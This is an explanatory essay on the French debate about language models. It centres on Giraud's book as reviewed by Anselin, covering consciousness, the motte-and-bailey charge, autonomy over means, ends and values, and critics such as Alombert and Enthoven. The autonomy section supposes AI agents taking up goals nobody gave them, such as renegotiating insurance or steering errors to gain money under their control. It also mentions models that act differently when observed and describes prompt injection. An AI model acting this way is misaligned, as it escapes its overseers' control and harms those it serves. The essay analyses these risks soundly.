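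Anselin regrets that the book does not explore the more radical view of the philosopher Michel Bitbol, who holds that cognition is rooted in a living body. If Bitbol is right, functionalists are wrong from the start to treat living matter as one possible material among others. Anselin adds that approaches like Bitbol's give reason for caution about carrying words like "attention" and "understanding" over from people to computation. In a transformer, "attention" means a weighted average, but the name makes it easy to imagine something that notices. Giraud's argument about representations doesn't rely on such words, since it rests on experiments that alter a network's activity. His functionalism is more open to these criticisms, and he doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Anselin on this or the other objections.

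### Comparing models with theories of consciousness

After the Chinese room, Giraud asks whether LLMs have structural properties like those neuroscientists describe in certain models of consciousness. Anselin doesn't name these models, but global workspace theory, one of the best known, can serve as an example. It holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that broadcasts it to many specialised processes in the brain. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running list of numbers and adds to it for later layers to use, which is a little like broadcasting. But according to the theory, the brain's workspace holds very little at once, so contents must compete to enter it, and it isn't obvious that a transformer has such a bottleneck.

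A close match would be evidence only to someone who already thinks structure is what matters, and Searle doesn't. He imagines a person opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and holds that neither the person nor the pipes would understand anything. In his view, the pipes copy the form of the brain's activity but not its power to produce mental states. Theories of consciousness also disagree, so a model could meet the criteria of one and fail those of another.

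It is also unclear whether one would be testing the network or the role it plays. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan asks whether it could ever make sense to call an AI agent conscious when it imitates human behaviour and is arguably only playing a role. A theory about brains can be compared with the network's structure, but a role it plays for one conversation has no separate structure to examine. Anselin reports that Giraud compares such theories with the structure of LLMs, but does not report that he considers LLMs conscious.

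### The retreat to a vaguer claim

Giraud also accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of a "motte-and-bailey" fallacy, named after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is an open yard, pleasant to live in but hard to defend, and the motte is the fortified mound where people retreat under attack. For Giraud, the bailey is the bold claim that no machine will ever do some particular task. When a machine does it, the defender retreats to the motte, a vague and inexpressible difference between humans and machines.

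The mathematician Giuseppe Longo makes one such bold claim in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, an essay for a 2025 collection. Anselin doesn't list Longo among the targets, but the essay makes a good test. It states that LLMs cannot produce proofs by contradiction, because these require longer chains of connections than present methods, and perhaps any possible methods, can handle. Such a proof assumes the opposite of what one wants to show and derives an absurdity. For example, to prove that there are infinitely many primes, one supposes that a finite list contains them all, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result has a prime factor that isn't on the list, so the list was incomplete.

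Longo's claim was wrong. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro lists olympiad problems among the things that LLMs now solve, and olympiad proofs often use contradiction. Models have since proved theorems that no human had proved.

Longo's essay also contains the broader claim, so it would be unfair to say that he then retreated. He argues that humans invent new meanings, and that meaning originates in the action of an organism in space. A jazz singer who varies a standard in front of an audience takes a risk, and feeling that risk shapes the invention. This claim can be put into words, and part of it can be checked. Longo holds that every new proof in mathematics requires new concepts. Since models now prove new theorems, either they invent concepts or new proofs don't always need them. The part about emotion and risk may be true, but it no longer predicts that a machine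 will fail at anything, and to that extent Giraud's charge applies.

The charge doesn't apply to Searle, who assumed from the start that the machine's answers were perfect. Gilestro describes a related habit closer to Searle's position, the "mimicry trap", in which people acknowledge a performance but deny that it is evidence of intelligence. Thomas Jefferson, for example, dismissed the poetry of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, as imitation without real creativity. Prejudice explains that case, but sometimes the sceptic is right. GPT's queen sacrifice could have come from a common sequence of moves. Telling imitation from intelligence takes tests on unfamiliar cases rather than a general rule about mimicry.

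Anselin suggests that the book should push people who believe humans are different to stop appealing to something ineffable and examine precisely how human speech differs from machine text. Communicative intent is an obvious place to start, because it is the part of the parrot argument that the chess experiments do not refute.

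## What does Giraud say about AI risk, and what part does he play in the French debate?

Whether a language model can intend anything matters for safety as well as for the theory of meaning. Giraud takes this up in the last part of *La Parole aux machines*, where he asks whether people can align LLMs. Alignment has two targets, the designers' intentions and human interests, which can conflict. If a gambling company builds a chatbot to keep customers betting and it works, the chatbot serves its designers but not its users.

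Writers on AI safety often go further and discuss existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Anselin's review includes no estimate from Giraud of how likely that is or when it might happen. It describes his analysis of what models do on their own and of research that might help keep them in check. The experiment that made Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge is relevant because researchers who understand a model's inner workings may be able to limit its tendency to lie or manipulate. But they would first have to find the right pattern, and changing it can have side effects, as it did with the pawns in Karvonen's chess network.

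### Autonomy over means, ends and values

Giraud distinguishes three forms of autonomy. A system has autonomy over means if it can plan how to reach a goal, over ends if it can choose its goals, and over values if it can change its principles. Anselin takes the book to imply that LLMs have all three to varying degrees.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model connected to tools such as email and a web browser) to book the cheapest train to Lyon. The direct train is full, so the agent combines two tickets with a change at Dijon. Nobody specified that route, but the goal is still the company's, so this is autonomy over means. If the agent then starts renegotiating the company's insurance, it is pursuing an end that nobody gave it. The agent would have autonomy over values if it had always put price first, then read about carbon emissions while looking at timetables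 and put emissions first in every booking from then on.

Autonomy over means is easy to find, since an agent that couldn't plan would be of little use. It is harder to establish that an agent has autonomy over ends, because a goal that looks new may be a step towards the old one. For example, the agent might have found that the insurance covers train tickets.

Autonomy over values is the most doubtful of the three. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a change of principle in one conversation usually disappears in the next. Most lasting changes come from the developers' training. According to Anselin, the book discusses models that seem to adopt moral positions nobody explicitly programmed. Such cases suggest that training can produce principles the designers didn't choose, but a model can have such principles without having revised any. Giraud also discusses models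 that behave differently when someone is testing or observing them.

### Can a simulator have values of its own?

Anselin objects that this typology doesn't fit well with the rest of the book. If LLMs are simulators without intentions, as Giraud holds, it may be too anthropomorphic to credit them with autonomy over values. Anselin would rather say that a complex statistical system gives unpredictable results when conditions change than that a machine is hiding its goals, but accepts that the practical effects, including the danger, may be similar.

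The two claims can be reconciled if "simulator" describes the network and "autonomy" describes the character it simulates. A network that continues a story about an embezzler has no plan to steal anything, although the embezzler does. The text is harmless as long as it stays in the story, but if it includes commands that a bank's computer carries out, real money is lost even though the network didn't intend to steal it. On this reading, values change when the network switches to a character with different principles. That is a real risk, but "autonomy" is a slightly misleading word for it, since the first character doesn't choose to be replaced.

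Giraud's functionalism makes this solution harder for him to accept. For a functionalist, any state that plays the causal role of a goal is a goal, so if something inside a trained model steers its behaviour towards the same result in many situations, Giraud can't dismiss it as a mere simulation of a goal. His best option is probably to keep the word "simulator" for completion models and accept that further training can turn them into something closer to agents. Reasoning models, which developers train to reach correct results, are the obvious candidates.

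Experiments could also help distinguish hidden goals from mere unpredictability. If new conditions only disturb the system, its errors should go in all directions. An agent managing a budget, for example, would sometimes spend too much and sometimes too little. If it made a hundred errors in different settings and ninety increased the money under its control, "unpredictable" would be a poor description. Researchers could then look for the pattern of activity behind the errors and change it, as Karvonen did with the pawn.

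An AI that builds its own successor would have autonomy over values in the most literal sense, because it would help decide what principles the successor learns. In 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that the AI industry was playing with people's lives. Sanchez (2026), in *IA : faut-il craindre d'être anéantis d'ici dix ans*, reports that the message passed 100 million views in one night, and stresses that Coxon was warning about AI that improves itself without humans, not calling today's models dangerous. Such a warning from someone who worked inside a leading laboratory makes the scenario harder to dismiss as a philosopher's invention, though it doesn't establish how likely the scenario is.

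Sanchez, who runs the company Generix, is at least as worried that people will gradually stop making decisions themselves, which could happen without the machines revolting. He cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which society is so well organised that nobody suffers or makes choices.

### Alombert and the myth of superintelligence

The philosopher Anne Alombert has a much more developed version of this worry. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, she calls superintelligence a mythology. She finds it in the open letter that Elon Musk and others published in March 2023, which warned that "digital minds" might threaten humanity's future. In her view, words such as "intelligent" and "learning" encourage people to see machines as doubles of themselves, with a separate existence. She takes this criticism from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. She also follows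 another philosopher, Georges Canguilhem, in arguing that talk of conscious machines hides the people who make the decisions. She sees instead an industrial revolution that automates mental work, under the control of a few private companies.

Alombert therefore asks what the technology does to minds and societies. She starts from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a remedy for bad memory. The king replies that people who rely on written texts will stop exercising their memories and will repeat things they haven't understood. Alombert extends the argument from memory to expression, in these steps:

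1. People who let a chatbot write for them get less practice in expressing themselves.
2. The chatbot favours probable wording, so unusual ways of putting things become rarer.
3. Its output ends up online, and developers train later models on it, which makes the next generation of text more uniform still.

*Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) is a three-way conversation about Alombert's work. One of the other speakers quotes her summary of the danger, a play on words which says that people should fear the loss of singular ways of speaking, not the technological "singularity", the moment when AI is supposed to overtake us.

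The third step has some experimental support from a paper in *Nature* that Alombert cites, which shows that models get worse when developers train them on generated text. The second step, that these systems eliminate everything new, is too strong as she states it, because models have produced new mathematical proofs. Her conclusion could still be right about everyday writing, because a few original proofs would do little to stop millions of emails and essays from sounding alike.

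The charge of mythology is a weaker objection to Giraud's concern. Companies may well profit from talk of superintelligence, but that doesn't show self-improving AI is impossible. Alombert also denies that an algorithmic consciousness is coming, but the risk doesn't depend on one. Giraud's typology is about what a system can do, and an agent that transfers money to the wrong account causes the same loss whether or not it is conscious.

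Alombert does point to a real gap in alignment as people usually describe it. If the designers' intentions are the problem, making a model follow them faithfully makes things worse. The gambling chatbot is a small example, and her own example is the chatbot that says "I". She argues that companies use the pronoun to make people attached to a product, and that chatbots should not use it. Research that made models more obedient to their developers would not stop companies from doing this.

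The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. Alombert recommends small, specialised models with controlled data, partly because agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Someone who worries about AI choosing its own goals has a reason to want the same kind of model, since a small translation program has little opportunity to do so. When discussing disinformation, Alombert also cites a book co-written by Lê Nguyên Hoang, Giraud's guest in the January 2023 video on ChatGPT.

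### An essay contest and its critics

Anselin says the book particularly criticises the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven and the engineer Luc Julia. The blurb for Enthoven's *L'Esprit artificiel* (2024) concedes that AI is upending science, law, medicine and warfare, but says it is useless in philosophy. Enthoven's argument centres on a contest from 14 June 2023, when he and ChatGPT each wrote an essay on the day of the philosophy exam for the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving diploma.

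Eight days earlier, Pessis (2023) had described the plan in the Le Figaro article *Épreuve du bac de philo*. Enthoven and ChatGPT would answer a question from that morning's exam in one hour instead of the usual four. Someone would then copy out both essays by hand so that the markers couldn't tell them apart by their presentation. The markers were Éliette Abécassis, a novelist who had taught philosophy at university, and Lev Fraenckel, a philosophy teacher with his own YouTube channel. Two professors were giving ChatGPT information about the syllabus and possible questions, and teaching it to outline an essay. The organiser, Armand Derhy, who directs a business and technology school in Paris, wanted the event to be playful rather than scientific.

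The question was "Is happiness a matter of reason?" ChatGPT got 11 out of 20 and Enthoven got 20, according to an article from the Belgian newspaper L'Écho that Jorion (2024) reposted in *Intelligence artificielle*. Since 10 is the pass mark in France, ChatGPT passed.

This is weak evidence even about the ChatGPT of 2023. Each side wrote only one essay, so nobody knows how much the mark would have varied with another attempt or another question. Copying the essays hid the handwriting but not the style. Abécassis had told Le Figaro that she would need only a few sentences, or a paragraph or two, to tell them apart, and that no machine could ever have the human quality she expected in Enthoven's. If she recognised the essays, her marking wasn't blind, and she had already said which one she expected to be better.

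Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist who works on AI, repeated the contest in 2024 with GPT-4 as the contestant and AI models as the markers:

| Marker | GPT-4's essay | Enthoven's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| ChatGPT | 17.6/20 | 13.6/20 |

These marks aren't reliable either. ChatGPT preferred the essay written by its own model by four points, while Claude, from a different company, found the two essays equally good. The markers also differed by 5.4 points on Enthoven's essay. Still, the rerun shows how much the result depends on the model and the marker, which seriously weakens any permanent conclusion drawn from it.

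Fraenckel, who marked the essays, recalls in Gilbert's *Serial Thinker Interview* that Enthoven concluded AI could never do it. Fraenckel disagrees, and credits Giraud with showing, in a dialogue about the contest, that an AI can produce better philosophical problems than some teachers or students.

A "problem" here is the part of the French essay in which the writer turns the question into a conflict that needs resolving. For example, if happiness depends on reason, people should be able to learn it like geometry, yet some who reason very well are miserable. Stating such a conflict takes a few lines, and a model might do this well and still write a mediocre essay, so Giraud's finding is compatible with the 11 out of 20. The finding does contradict the claim that AI is useless in philosophy, since those few lines could help a student who doesn't know how to approach the question. It doesn't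 contradict Enthoven's other claim, which L'Écho reports as the thesis that a machine will never be a philosopher, because a tool can help with philosophy without being a philosopher.

Fraenckel attributes the disagreement to Enthoven's "spiritualist" tradition, which gives the mind a special status outside nature. He finds it odd that some philosophers call themselves materialists and still insist that AI will never be conscious. This isn't quite the contradiction he suggests, because a materialist could reply that consciousness needs a living body, as Bitbol holds. The materialist would then have to explain what the body contributes.

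Julia objects to the term "artificial intelligence" as an engineer. ActuIA's *Luc Julia* describes him as a co-designer of the voice assistant Siri and dates his book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") to January 2019. More recently, PYMNTS's *Siri's Original Co-Designer Says Apple's 'Fear of Not Being Perfect' Hampers Siri* gives his post as chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault. The book came out almost four years before ChatGPT, so even if it was right about the systems of its time, readers can't treat it as an assessment of today's LLMs.

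### Audience, press and policy

Another YouTuber, Ego, has the largest audience for AI risk in this French debate. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, reports in a funding application that Ego's video on the subject passed 4 million views in its first months. The centre had given about 20 hours of free advice, checking facts, refining arguments and keeping the script from being so gloomy that it might paralyse viewers. Such advice doesn't guarantee a large audience, since CeSIA also spent about 10 hours helping the channel IA Mania, whose video got 25,000 views.

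According to the same application, popular science channels typically get 100,000 to 500,000 views per video. If Giraud's videos get that many, Ego's single video got 8 to 40 times as many views as one of his. CeSIA doesn't mention Giraud, so its success with Ego isn't evidence of his influence.

View counts don't show what people learned. One commenter on the application, Clément Dumas, gave a university talk on AI safety and found that many of the students had seen Ego's video and already knew the basics of alignment. This is encouraging, though Dumas supports the project. *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime*, a post on the French forum LinuxFr, discusses whether a superintelligence could keep backup copies of itself and praises a Monsieur Phi video for how well it treats the same puzzle in the human case. So at least one viewer has applied an argument from the channel to a new problem.

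Ego's video, Enthoven's contest and Giraud's book drew different kinds of press attention. After Ego's video, TF1, the main French television channel, asked CeSIA for an internal presentation, and a documentary company also got in touch. Le Figaro covered Enthoven's contest before it took place, and L'Écho was still writing about it ten months later. The most substantial piece on Giraud is Anselin's review, which examines his arguments in detail, calling the book a success as teaching but disputing its opening claim.

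The others' effects on policy are easier to trace. ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?*, a seminar announcement, describes CeSIA as an official evaluator for the European Union's AI Act and the leader of an international initiative, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Alombert is a former member of the Conseil national du numérique, a French advisory council on digital affairs, where she worked on "algorithmic pluralism", a proposal to make social networks let users choose recommendation algorithms from other providers. In the conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, she says that two official reports, one on the news media and one from a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok, have adopted it as a recommendation, which is a step towards a law.

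There is no sign that Giraud has played a comparable role. Any effect he has had on policy would have come through his viewers and readers. CeSIA argues that this route matters because much is already known about AI risks and the difficulty is getting that knowledge to the public. The centre was asking for money to do this work, so it had an interest in the argument, and its evidence is views, comments and enquiries rather than changes in policy.
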